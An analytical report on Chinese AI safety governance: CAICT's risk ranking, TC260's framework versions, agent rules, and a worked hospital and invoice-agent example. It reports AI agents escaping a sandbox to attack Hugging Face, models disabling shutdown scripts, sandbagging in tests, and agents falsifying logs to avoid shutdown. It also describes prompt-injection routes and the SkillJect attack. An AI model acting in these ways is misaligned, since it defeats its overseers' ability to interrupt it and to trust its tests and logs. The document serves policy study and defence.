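- Loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), together with AI that becomes aware of itself, gets "medium-low priority". CAICT considers the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term.
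- Low priority can apply to uses still at the proof-of-concept stage.

Weighing severity against likelihood is a sensible way to rank risks, and CAICT did recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation. But the ranking depends heavily on the estimate of likelihood, which CAICT made eight months before the attack on Hugging Face. CAICT also tied loss of control to AGI and self-awareness. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed neither, so CAICT could have kept its view of AGI and still given higher priority to agents that escape a sandbox.

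CAICT's tests are consistent with its ranking. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included questions about "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". Its update for early 2025 covered only hallucination, the invention of false information. According to the November report, foreign testers concentrate more on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese testers look more at compliance with domestic laws and values. CAICT did take misuse seriously enough to publish a large test of whether coding models help with cyberattacks.

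Experts and leaders also differed at that month's World Internet Conference, which the CAC organised. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a report for the conference that warned of threats to "even human survival" and proposed emergency procedures for halting a model's deployment. Concordia AI found that the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety.

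*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), published by the Asia Society, collects conflicting impressions from visitors to the Shanghai conference in July 2026. Alvin Wang Graylin found that the leading laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. Contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. Several people at the laboratories blamed US chip controls, arguing that a company short of computing power will cut back on testing. This is plausible, but also convenient for companies that want the chips.

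Paul Triolo, who attended the same event, called Xi's reference to AI safety groundbreaking. He described a growing network of institutes that work on frontier risks, and said a leading safety researcher had joked to him that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me". The two accounts are compatible, since much of Triolo's covers research institutes and Graylin's is mainly about companies and regulators. Graylin's account of the laboratories deserves particular weight because the laboratories train the models. His account of the regulators may have become outdated sooner, given what Wang said six weeks later.

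### Chinese replies to the call for a slower pace

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) summarises his three proposals: outside evaluators with permanent access to the laboratories, common safety standards among the leading developers, and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the call.

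The Chinese state press treated the proposal as a trap. China Daily called the appeals from Amodei, Altman and Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, and compared the proposal to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The Global Times, a nationalist Party newspaper, wrote of a "Cold War playbook" and accused Amodei of pursuing commercial interests. Guo, at the foreign ministry, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" on 14 September, a day before he himself warned about AI getting out of control.

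The suspicion had some basis. According to Mint, Amodei has argued that democracies should keep their lead over China, and he supports chip restrictions and other measures that would widen it by slowing Chinese progress. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should join a slowdown whose best-known advocate wants it to stay behind. Amodei's other argument was about whether developers can control the models they are now building, and the editorials covered this much less. The Global Times mentioned "risks of loss of control", but only to argue that excluding China would increase them.

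Chinese officials did not respond with their own slowdown plan or anything like Amodei's permanent evaluators. CNA reports that China instead relies on its own mix of rules, standards and tests, while the government promotes AI in every industry. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, told Reuters that experts in the two countries "largely agree on AI risks" but differ over how to frame and rank them. His group works to bring the two sides together, so he has reason to stress the agreement, though Wang's warning about sandboxes would have been unremarkable in Washington or London.

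### Three explanations

Officials may speak of losing control of AI because they truly fear a catastrophe. If so, they should say so at home as well as abroad, and be willing to give something up to prevent it. They have raised the issue at home. Emergency planners listed AI safety in 2025, and Xi spoke of loss of control inside the Politburo six months before he did so in Shanghai. There is less evidence that they would give something up. In a policy on agents in May 2026, three government bodies named "operational loss of control" as a risk, and standards officials are drafting a mandatory standard, but neither measure has held back a frontier model so far. Officials are able to delay releases, as they did in 2023 when companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules, but there is no public case of them doing so over loss of control.

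One speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* makes the more modest claim that the leaders had put AI safety on the agenda by early 2026 but "haven't made up their mind" about it. That fits the period up to the spring well, but by September the CAC, at least, had taken a more definite position.

One explanation is that officials speak of losing control of AI in order to extend political control. The strongest evidence for this is Chen's article and the content check that every public chatbot has to pass. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes an "unwavering focus" on information content in the Party, though it also reports growing concern about loss of control among the Party's technical advisers. New duties to monitor agents would also give the state more information about what companies and users are doing. But this explanation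 doesn't account for Wang's remarks, because an agent that attacks a production server is dangerous regardless of politics. The CAC also didn't need a new danger to gain power over chatbots, since it already decides which of them may launch.

Diplomatic aims may partly explain these statements. Xi spoke in Shanghai the day after 29 countries founded a new AI organisation based there, and the September statements came shortly before he was due to meet Donald Trump. Lu argues that as Chinese models approach the frontier, China gains more from showing foreign governments that it shares their concerns. Antena 3 reports that officials who raised AI safety with their US counterparts also warned them against banning Chinese open-source models. Past talks also give some reason for suspicion, since an analyst quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) says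 China used talks under the Biden administration mainly to gather information and often sent diplomats without technical expertise.

Diplomacy can explain the timing of these statements and why Guo could attack fearmongering on Monday and warn of runaway AI on Tuesday, but it cannot explain a domestic emergency plan, which was of little use for impressing foreigners. The record best fits a limited form of the first explanation, in which officials worry about hacking and escaping agents, which they have now seen, and much less about human extinction. CAICT's ranking is one way to check this. If its researchers still give loss of control a medium-to-low priority after the incidents of 2026, Xi's words will have had little effect on the people who test the models.

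## The AI Safety Governance Framework, versions 1.0 to 3.0

CAICT gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority in 2025, but TC260 has paid it more attention every year in its AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework lists AI risks and suggested remedies, and it sets much of the agenda for Chinese AI standards. TC260 published *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) on 9 September 2024, version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, each during the annual national cybersecurity week. None of the versions is binding.

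### How a voluntary document gains weight

The CAC guides the work, and TC260 brings together the drafters. The national computer emergency team, CNCERT, organised the drafting of version 2.0, and Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements, alongside research laboratories, universities and technical institutes close to the government. The official notice for version 3.0, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names two CAC institutes instead of CNCERT, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the Data and Technology Support Centre. A Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, counts 26 drafting organisations, so CNCERT may still have taken part.

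Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, said in a state television interview carried by 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that version 3.0 is not mandatory, but that regulators can use it as a ruler to measure a company against. If a chatbot leaked its users' medical questions, for example, officials could fine the company under the Personal Information Protection Law, by up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, but not for ignoring the framework. The framework would give them a description of what a careful company would have done. Wen gave no example of a regulator using it in this way.

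Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 to the AI Risk Management Framework that the US standards institute NIST published in 2023, which is also voluntary. They expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster. They also conclude that TC260 was writing mainly for Chinese officials and companies, even though the first two versions came with official English translations and TC260 presented version 1.0 as a way of carrying out China's Global AI Governance Initiative. The CAC released version 2.0 at a domestic event, a week before a United Nations meeting where it could have had a foreign audience, and version 1.0 had already led to domestic standards.

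That still seems right for version 3.0, although diplomats have begun to use it too. ETV Bharat reported that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun cited it the day after its release, when reporters asked him about warnings from US researchers.

### Three classes of risk

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks by where they come from:

- Inherent risks are faults in the technology: in models, algorithms, data, or the chips and software they run on. Examples are invented answers, poisoned training data and stolen model weights.
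- Application risks arise when people use AI, whether carelessly or with bad intentions. An attacker might hijack an agent's login, or a surgical robot might injure a patient.
- Derivative risks are the effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, such as lost jobs. TC260 also puts AI that escapes human control here.

Sources disagree about when the third class, derivative risks, appeared. Geopolitechs finds all three classes in version 1.0, whereas Wen says version 1.0 concentrated on inherent and application risks and version 2.0 added the derivative ones. The disagreement is mostly about labels, since version 1.0 did mention effects on employment, in one vague sentence that also covered fertility and education.

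The classes help explain a distinction Xi Jinping drew in Shanghai between "inherent" and "secondary" risks. Rebecca Arcesati thought the distinction might hint at flaws in the design of models. The English headings of version 3.0 use "inherent" for such flaws and "secondary" as one of two translations of the derivative class. Xi was probably using TC260's vocabulary, which supports Arcesati's reading.

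Version 3.0 spreads loss of control across three classes of risk. Suppose an agent disables its own shutdown script and then breaks into another company's server to finish its task. Disabling the script is an inherent risk, under "behaviour that deviates from expectations", while the break-in is an application risk, under autonomous cyberattacks. The general possibility that AI slips out of human control is a derivative risk. This division is untidy, but it is more practical than CAICT's ranking, which tied loss of control to artificial general intelligence. A developer can test today whether an agent disables its shutdown script, without predicting when general intelligence will arrive.

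### What each version added

Version 1.0 set out principles, including a "people-centered approach" and "developing AI for good", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024). It also called for tiered management of AI applications and a system for tracing AI services, as MLex's *Update to China's AI framework* (2024) reported. Its most unusual passage covered far-future risks, which in 2024 were predictions not based on any incident. Geopolitechs describes an extreme scenario in which AI becomes self-aware and escapes human control, and Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* adds that the framework recognises that AI could obtain resources, replicate itself and seek power.

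Version 2.0 made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. A new appendix on trustworthy AI listed human control first and required people to make the final decision at critical stages. TC260 suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology, who wrote an official explainer, considered the attention to extreme risks one of the most important changes.

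Sheehan and Singer read version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the dangers of open-weight models. TC260 worried that a fault in a popular base model can spread to every product built on it, and that criminals can retrain an open model for harmful purposes. It proposed only to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread, a remedy Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. This addresses only the first worry, because a criminal who deliberately retrains a model isn't inheriting a flaw.

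The remedy for weapons was more concrete but had a similar gap. TC260 warned that terrorists might learn about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. One of its countermeasures was to exclude such sensitive material from the training data. That may reduce the information the model absorbs in training, but it does not stop the model from retrieving the same material when it answers.

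TC260 gave agents and robots their own headings in version 3.0 because AI products had changed. Wen dates the change to late 2025, when models went from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so an agent's actions online can now affect the physical world. For agents, the framework lists misuse of identity and permissions, planning errors, compromised tools and corrupted memory. For robots, it covers faulty perception, dangerous movements, unhealthy relationships with users, and failures that spread through a group, as when one machine in an automated warehouse sets off a chain of accidents.

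A box in the chapter on inherent risks describes three kinds of behaviour that the industry had reported:

- Some models refused to stop when a user told them to shut down, and changed or disabled the shutdown script.
- Some recognised that they were in a test, then deliberately did worse or concealed what they had done to get a better verdict.
- Some broke out of an isolated test environment to raise their scores, and intruded into real systems outside.

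TC260 names no model or company, but the last item closely matches the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents two months earlier. TC260 adds that such behaviour calls into question whether people can interrupt a model and whether safety tests are valid. The second concern applies to China's own security assessment before launch, which assumes that a chatbot answers the assessor's 1,000 questions as it would answer the public's. A model that recognises the test might answer differently.

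In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 adds another warning, that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress as models and algorithms learn to improve themselves. It says people should watch whether the technology's speed and direction exceed human foresight and control. It discusses this trend separately from its list of faults in models.

The same version also promotes regulatory sandboxes, in which officials let a company try out a new product under supervision and with some tolerance for mistakes. According to OhmyNews, version 3.0 provides for entry criteria by sector and for conditions under which a company is exempt from liability. A hospital, for example, might try out an agent on one ward before a full set of rules exists. The risk that companies will use sandboxes to get around the rules depends largely on how strict the entry criteria turn out to be in each sector.

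Each version of the framework is more detailed than the last, but the added detail has not changed its legal status. Commentators tend to describe whichever version is newest as the one that makes the framework practical. Geopolitechs called version 1.0 a declaration and version 2.0 an instruction manual. A year later, OhmyNews called 1.0 a map, 2.0 its legend and 3.0 the manual.

### Grading a hospital agent

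Version 1.0 proposed only to grade AI systems. Version 2.0 introduced the grading of risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 grade risks by the same three factors: the setting in which people use the AI, its level of intelligence, and the scale of use. SESEC translates the five risk levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

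Sheehan and Singer found the scheme in version 2.0 high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", with the details left to each sector's regulators. TC260 has since begun to fill them in. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a national standard on grading, and it published the draft on 15 July 2026. *China's draft standard on AI application security classification*, from the consultancy page China Briefing, describes the method. A developer first classifies the application by its setting, its task, and its capability and autonomy, then judges how likely each risk is and how severe the harm would be. The application receives the highest grade given to any of its risks.

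Imagine an agent that reads patients' records, calculates drug doses and sends orders to the hospital pharmacy. Its developer could grade it in these steps:

1. Setting and task: healthcare, with control over treatment. The law firm Han Kun points out that the same error has different consequences in different places. A home robot that mistakes one person for another may invade someone's privacy, while a hospital device that does so can also disrupt treatment.
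2. Intelligence: high, because the agent plans several steps, uses the hospital's software and places orders without waiting for a doctor.
3. Scale: one hospital, for now.
4. Likelihood and severity: the developer goes through the five domains in the draft's appendix. The ratings below are illustrative.

| Domain | What could go wrong | Likelihood | Severity | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber systems | An attacker takes over the agent's account and copies records | Low | High | Considerable |
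| Information | The agent records an allergy that the patient does not have | Medium | Medium | Considerable |
| Physical world | The agent orders ten times the correct dose | Low | Very high | Major |
| Cognition and derivative risks | Doctors gradually stop checking its calculations | High | Low | Moderate |
| Ethics | It calculates worse doses for groups that are rare in its training data | Medium | Medium | Considerable |

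5. Overall grade: major, because the dosing error has the highest grade of the five.

If the hospital required a doctor to approve every order, the dosing error would become less likely. Its risk grade might then drop to "considerable", which would lower the agent's overall grade too. If 300 hospitals adopted the agent, one faulty update could harm patients in all of them on the same day, and the developer might have to raise the grade to "extremely serious". China Briefing lists three criteria for classification in the draft, and scale is not one of them, so it presumably affects the grade through the judgement of severity.

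The grading rule takes the highest risk grade from the five domains, so good results in four cannot offset a bad one in the fifth. The check before launch lacks this safeguard because it pools all the risks under one pass mark. However, the grading rule gives an application with one major risk the same grade as an application with ten.

A larger problem is that the ratings depend on judgment. Two careful developers could disagree about whether a tenfold overdose has a "low" or "medium" likelihood, and that rating decides the grade. Under the draft, developers and operators grade their own applications, and they have a reason to underestimate the risk. China Briefing advises companies to design products around a target grade to avoid more costly obligations. That is good advice if it leads the hospital to require a doctor's approval, but it could also encourage the developer to choose the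 lower of two plausible ratings.

A high grade also has few definite consequences so far. China Briefing thinks regulators may later attach stricter filing, assessment or licensing requirements to the upper levels, and that state-owned companies may require conformity in their tenders before any law does. Its page gives 13 September 2027 as the deadline for comments and calls the period unusually long. The year may be a mistake, since 13 September 2026 was exactly 60 days after publication.

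This approach suits applications better than frontier models. A developer may have a very capable model that only its own engineers use. Because the model isn't used in a sensitive setting such as a hospital and has few users, two of the three factors point to a low grade, however dangerous its abilities are. The filing rules also exempt it.

### Closed models and export controls

In version 3.0, TC260 criticizes both open and closed models in a single entry on unreliable safety mechanisms. Anyone can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and the developer cannot send a correction to every copy. A closed model's developer designs its safeguards alone, under rules that are not transparent. Outsiders can hardly audit or verify these safeguards, and users cannot adjust them.

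TC260's criticism of closed models is fair, and it applies equally to closed Chinese models. It also suits China, because leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek promote open-weight models while OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs closed. The natural remedy would be to give independent auditors access to closed models, but Chinese practice does little to correct the problem. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, China has not proposed permanent monitors inside AI companies.

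Under computing infrastructure, TC260 also writes that "individual countries" use technological monopolies and export controls to maliciously cut off the global AI supply chain, creating a prominent risk of losing chips, software, tools and services. It lists this among the inherent risks of AI, alongside hardware faults and backdoors. OhmyNews considers this the most notable clause in the document and argues that Beijing sees US technology controls as one of the dangers of AI.

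This is less strange than it sounds in English, because the Chinese word *anquan* has a broad meaning. Losing a supplier can also be a safety problem in the ordinary sense. For example, a hospital whose software vendor must stop sending updates will run an agent with known vulnerabilities. But an export control isn't a property of a model or a chip in the way that a backdoor is, and TC260's wording reads like a diplomatic protest. The appendix on trustworthy AI is political as well. According to OhmyNews, it includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to have to choose sides.

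Foreign readers should therefore be careful when they cite version 3.0 as evidence that China shares their concerns. It warns about AI systems that deceive, refuse to shut down or improve themselves, much as safety researchers abroad do. But it also contains China's objections to US policy, and Chinese negotiators can cite either part.

### What it asks of developers, and where the numbers stop

Version 1.0 of the framework gave separate advice to developers, providers and users. Version 2.0 reorganized the advice by stage of a system's life and included more than 30 measures. During research and development, for example, a company should be able to restore an earlier version of a model. Before deployment it should check outside tools for vulnerabilities, and during operation it should keep logs and watermark the output. Version 3.0 keeps this arrangement. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026),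 a report by the state broadcaster 央广网, says that companies should build safety into every step from design to retirement.

The same report describes how the drafters want all this to be checked. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies says companies should assess themselves, third parties should verify, and the regulator should review and make spot checks. He also wants tests to change with the technology and continue throughout a system's life. This would go well beyond the present filing, which officials rarely repeat when a developer updates its model. Li did not say which companies would need a third party, how often, or what would happen after a failure.

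His colleague Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, told the broadcaster that China urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of a model's guardrails. These are familiar problems in computer security and much easier to test for than a model that hides its abilities, so if testing for them is still incomplete, testing for deception is unlikely to be ready soon.

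The framework's main weakness as a tool for managing frontier risk is that it lacks thresholds where they would matter most. The entry on unexpected behaviour says that a model may deceive its evaluators, but not how often it must do so in tests before the developer should delay a release. The warning about self-improving AI sets no limit on how much of a developer's research AI may do. For catastrophic risks in general, the opening principles of version 3.0 call only for active study of common rules. TC260 can set numerical thresholds when it knows what to measure, as in its standard for chatbots, which has pass marks for both training data and answers.

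The vagueness can reasonably be defended. Nobody has a well-tested threshold for deception, and a bad one could do harm because companies would train their models to pass the test. TC260 can also respond quickly by revising the document every September, as the box on escaping models shows, whereas waiting for a mandatory standard would have taken a year or more. But the vagueness makes the framework less useful for judging companies, since a regulator applying "attention and vigilance" can reach almost any result.

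The opening principles also call for equal weight on development and safety, but they describe promoting innovation as the first priority. Sheehan and Singer likewise judged in 2025 that Beijing weighed the opportunities of AI more heavily than its risks in both words and practice. Version 3.0 puts little pressure on companies to hold back a model.

### Which items became standards

Most of the framework's practical effect comes through the standards that follow it. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. Some of those standards have since progressed quickly, while others have hardly progressed.

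| Item in the framework | What exists outside it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing AI services and their output (1.0) | Rules and a standard on labelling | Binding since September 2025 |
| Faulty training data (1.0) | GB/T 45652-2025 on training data and GB/T 45674-2025 on annotation | Recommended |
| Grading of risks (2.0) | National standard, draft of July 2026 | None yet |
| Misuse of open-weight models (2.0) | No entry among TC260's six priorities for 2026 | None |
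| Weapons knowledge (2.0) | No explicit entry among the 31 risks in the chatbot standard | None |
| Agents (3.0) | GB/Z 185-2026 on agent identity; a mandatory standard in drafting | Guidance; none yet |

The table doesn't prove that the framework caused each standard. TC260 had already published its basic requirements for chatbots, including limits on bad training data, before version 1.0 came out. The standard on agent identity also came before version 3.0, which OhmyNews describes as building on it. The drafters partly collect work that other groups in the same committee have begun, which may be one reason the framework predicts new standards so well.

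The items that advanced fastest resemble what Chinese regulators already did. Labels help officials trace content, and the data standards extend a check that providers already carried out. Measures against dangers that are new to the system have mostly remained advice. In a fuller copy of Wen's conversation, on 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer said that version 3.0 draws red lines for downloading and using open-source models. This goes further than the single remedy in version 2.0, but a prohibition in a voluntary document does little to restrain someone who downloads a model to misuse it.

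Agents are the exception among the newer dangers. Version 3.0 has a nine-page appendix on them, three times as long as the one on grading, and officials began writing binding requirements for agents before that version came out.

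## Rules and a mandatory standard for AI agents

China's check on public chatbots covers only the text they produce, so an agent can pass it and still take harmful actions, such as forwarding a confidential contract to a stranger. In early 2026, CAICT tested agents that run on users' own devices and found that they seldom produced harmful content but that many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks, according to AI Safety in China. The CAC still handles such products through the filing system it built for chatbots. etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026) reports that in September the CAC added three AI services for phones to its list, including Honor's YOYO Claw and Xiaomi's miclaw. These two names suggest agents similar to OpenClaw.

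### How an agent goes wrong

An agent that pays suppliers may use a browser, a mailbox, a database and a payment system. The model reads whatever those tools return, and it cannot always distinguish its owner's instructions from those someone has planted in a web page or an invoice. Lawyers writing on Mondaq describe hidden text in a PDF that leads a company's agent to collect customer data and send it outside the company, and a calendar invitation that makes an approval agent more likely to approve payments. An attacker can also gradually feed false fares into a travel-booking agent's memory until it approves orders at the wrong price.

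The chatbot assessment is poorly suited to catching these attacks because it tests the model's answers to prepared questions, while the attacks arrive after launch, through the agent's tools. The danger also depends largely on what the agent has permission to do. OpenClaw can run commands on a computer, open its files and control its browser, according to a guide from the industry alliance AIIA (2026) that CAICT and Tencent's cloud company helped write. Without those permissions, the same model could write a harmful command but not run it.

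### The Opinions of May 2026

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly issued their Implementation Opinions on agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates in full. Of the 38 items, 19 list uses the agencies want to promote, from factory scheduling to court paperwork, and ten deal with security and governance. The agencies are also working towards a State Council target for more than 70% of users to have adopted new smart devices, agents and similar applications by 2027.

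The agencies list loss of operational control as a security risk, alongside poisoned data, privacy leaks, tampered algorithms and system vulnerabilities, but do not define it. A CAC official told the press that agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions had created risks of leaked data, unauthorised operations and loss of control over behaviour. In this document, "loss of operational control" therefore seems to mean an agent doing things its user never allowed. That is a narrower concern than AI escaping human control altogether, and it is much easier to write rules about.

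The best-known passage of the Opinions concerns the ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour. A Reuters report in The Standard (2026) says the rules require this of developers, but the official wording is weaker. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, prints the Chinese text beside an English translation. The sentence appears under technical foundations, in an item on improving developers' toolchains. The agencies want tools such as anomaly detection developed to improve these four abilities, but they don't specify which company must have the tools or how quickly an agent has to stop.

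The agencies are more precise about who decides. They want clear boundaries between three kinds of decision, illustrated here with an office agent:

- decisions only the user may make, such as changing who can approve payments
- decisions the agent may make once the user has authorised them, such as paying a particular invoice
- decisions the agent may make alone, such as sorting the mail

The user keeps the right to know what the agent decides on its own and has the final say over those decisions. The agencies don't specify which decisions belong in which group, or when the user can exercise that final say. If the user can overrule the agent only after it acts, a misfiled email does little harm, but money paid to a fraudster may be lost.

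Supervision depends on the setting in which an agent is used and its possible impact. For sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the relevant ministry are to decide where agents may operate, and to use filing, testing and product recalls. For lower-risk fields, the agencies rely on self-assessment, reporting, platforms' own rules and industry self-regulation. Sorting agents by setting is difficult because office work, which the agencies give as an example of a lower-risk field, can involve both an agent that summarises meetings and one that can transfer all the money out of a company's bank account. The second should face stricter supervision because of its impact, but the agencies provide no test for deciding when an agent in a lower-risk field needs it.

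### What force the Opinions have

Like other policy opinions, the Opinions create no penalties of their own and set no date for duties to begin. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), the official English report, calls them implementation guidelines, and the lawyers on Mondaq call them a policy document. The separate rules for companion chatbots became enforceable on 15 July 2026, and some accounts mistakenly say that the Opinions did too, with compulsory filing for agents. Officials are to apply the filing, testing and recalls in the Opinions under other laws and standards, and only in the sensitive sectors.

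MIIT has applied more direct pressure through the network access licence that phones, tablets and wearable devices need, like other telecoms equipment. On 6 November it issued a notice covering such devices with pre-installed agents. According to IT之家, the manufacturer must now have the agent's compatibility with the device verified during the licence test and undergo a fraud risk assessment. App stores must set deadlines for agents that have not completed the verification, or remove them.

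The notice also applies to updates, which the chatbot filing rarely covers. A manufacturer that wants to upgrade an agent on phones already in use must send MIIT a plan stating the timing, number of users, functions and security measures. After the rollout it sends a report, and it may offer the service formally only once experts have evaluated it. The technology site 天极网 reports that CAICT and other testing bodies will build a register of agent versions and the device models they work with. This gives officials a real means of control, though the notice deals more with compatibility, fraud and telecoms than with models that deceive their testers. The licence test also does not cover agents downloaded to a laptop from an open-source site.

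### The standards in preparation

In spring 2026 TC260 published a 90-page report on agent safety, organised around how an agent perceives, plans, remembers and acts. The report lists 11 threats, with countermeasures for each. AI Safety in China notes that most of the threats are near-term problems, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. The report also includes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways to intervene in a running system, which would also matter for loss of control.

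TC260 proposed eight new standards in the report and wants six of them within one to two years. The first of the six is a general security framework, and the others cover testing, connections between agents, groups of agents working together and the classification of applications. On 29 July, cybersecurity standard setters published draft requirements for how agents interact with one another and with outside tools. According to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026), the draft would extend China's rules beyond content and training data if the committee adopts it.

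The guidance on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026, came from a different committee, the AI subcommittee of the national body for information technology standards. MIIT organised more than 70 companies, universities and institutes to help write it, according to the state news site 新华网. Its seven parts cover overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, and how agents describe their abilities, find each other, interact and call tools. The organisers issued the first codes, more than 2,000 of them, for agents in key industries at a meeting in Beijing on 21 July, etnet reports.

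An identity code can help an investigator find the company behind an agent. It does not make the agent safer, and a criminal has no reason to apply for one. The codes are voluntary for now, but the market regulator plans to make the identity standards mandatory when the time is right, according to etnet. In its November notice, MIIT already tells companies to refer to the GB/Z 185 series when they give agents on phones a unique code. Standards for auditing agents and for transactions between them are to follow.

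The most important project is the mandatory national standard "Basic security requirements for agent applications". Its main drafters are China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator; the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI); and the computer emergency response team CNCERT. The CAC is in charge of the standard, which covers agent products and services for the public. Xinhuanet reports that the drafters want to turn general red lines into testable technical requirements that regulators could use for supervision and market access. Concordia AI's Brian Tse told Reuters that it would be the world's first such standard.

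The project entered the official plan only in July 2026, and the announcement gives no completion date. The standard would apparently not cover a Chinese laboratory's internal tests of agents, which the chatbot rules don't cover either. This gap is at least as important as the delay, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of an internal test, not a public product.

### An office agent that pays invoices

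Until the standard exists, companies have to work from voluntary advice. The second appendix of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 covers managing the risks of agents, and law firms and AIIA have published practical guides. The following example applies the lawyers' advice to an invented trading company whose agent reads the invoice mailbox and arranges payments. The agent receives an email that seems to come from a regular supplier, with new bank details and a hidden instruction for the agent to pay at once.

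The company has given the agent its own identity and recorded which department it acts for. Lawyers writing on Mondaq advise against letting several agents share a powerful account, because that makes it hard to tell later which agent sent the money.

The agent also has as few permissions as possible. It can open the invoice mailbox but not the director's mail, and it can prepare a payment but not release one or add a new payee. Each permission covers one task and expires. The agent does not inherit all the rights of the employee who uses it, and any other agent it calls does not inherit the first agent's rights. If the payment system enforces these limits, the hidden text can at worst produce a draft payment.

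A person then has to approve the draft. The lawyers recommend that the purchasing department check it first and the finance department second, with management approving large sums. The payment system must block any payment without approval. Another article on Mondaq explains that an instruction in the agent's prompt is not enough, because the model may stop following it during a long task or an attacker may override it. A fluent explanation of why an invoice is urgent may also fool a busy manager, so it would help to show the old and new bank details side by side. The company lets the agent sort mail and draft replies without asking, because people who receive too many requests start to approve them mechanically.

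The company logs who authorised each action, for what purpose and for how long, and does not let the agent edit or delete the log. In tests by researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile, agents facing a possible shutdown falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. Eight of ten leading models misbehaved in more than 65% of the cases, AI Safety in China reports. The test cases were dilemmas in which the agent could finish its task only by doing something malicious, so the rate in an ordinary office should be much lower. But China Mobile is also a main drafter of the mandatory standard, so the drafters are unlikely to overlook the finding.

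To notice trouble early, the company watches for unusual tool calls, large transfers of data out of the company, repeated attempts at a failed task and a rise in requests that staff reject. If it has to stop the agent, it should cancel the agent's account and payment credentials instead of relying on the agent to obey a shutdown command. Recovery is harder, because a program can restore a deleted file from a backup but may not be able to get money back from a stranger's bank account. Researchers at Tianjin University reported success rates above 90% for a system that detects incidents, repairs the damage and stops them from recurring, which they tested on agents that write code, use computers or control robots.

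AIIA's guide covers agents from deployment to being taken offline, and the lawyers want companies to set rules for how long they keep logs and memory. They give the example of an administrator's agent that kept a login key in its memory, which an ordinary user later got the agent to use. When the trading company retires its agent, it should therefore remove the program, cancel every credential, clear the memory and keep the logs for as long as an investigator might need them.

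### What an inspector could check

An inspector visiting the company could confirm some of these safeguards in an afternoon, but confirming others would require a standard that does not exist yet.

| Safeguard | What an inspector could do now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Match each agent to an account, an owner and a code | A duty to hold a code |
| Least privilege | List the agent's permissions and try a forbidden payment | An agreed limit for each type of task |
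| Human approval | Try to release a payment without it | A way to tell whether the approver really looked |
| Logging | Compare the log with the bank's records | A required level of detail and storage period |
| Interruption | Cancel the credentials and time how long the agent keeps acting | A maximum time |
| Recovery | Restore a test system after a staged incident | A success rate, and an answer for losses nobody can reverse |
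| No loss of operational control | Stage attacks and count the failures | A definition and a pass mark |

The last row is the hardest. Suppose the inspector sends the agent 300 emails with hidden instructions, and none of them leads to a forbidden payment. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, and an attacker can send thousands of emails. The result also depends on the quality of the attacks. AI Safety in China describes a tool called SkillJect that hides malicious code in the add-on packages that coding agents use. It succeeded in 95% of attempts across four models, compared with 11% for simple planted instructions, so an inspector who tried only the simple attack would greatly overestimate the agents' safety.

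The mandatory standard will therefore need to specify which attacks to use in tests and how often to update them. The chatbot standard already requires companies to update their test questions every month. If the new standard requires only that an agent "resist" planted instructions, the inspector will have as much discretion as before.

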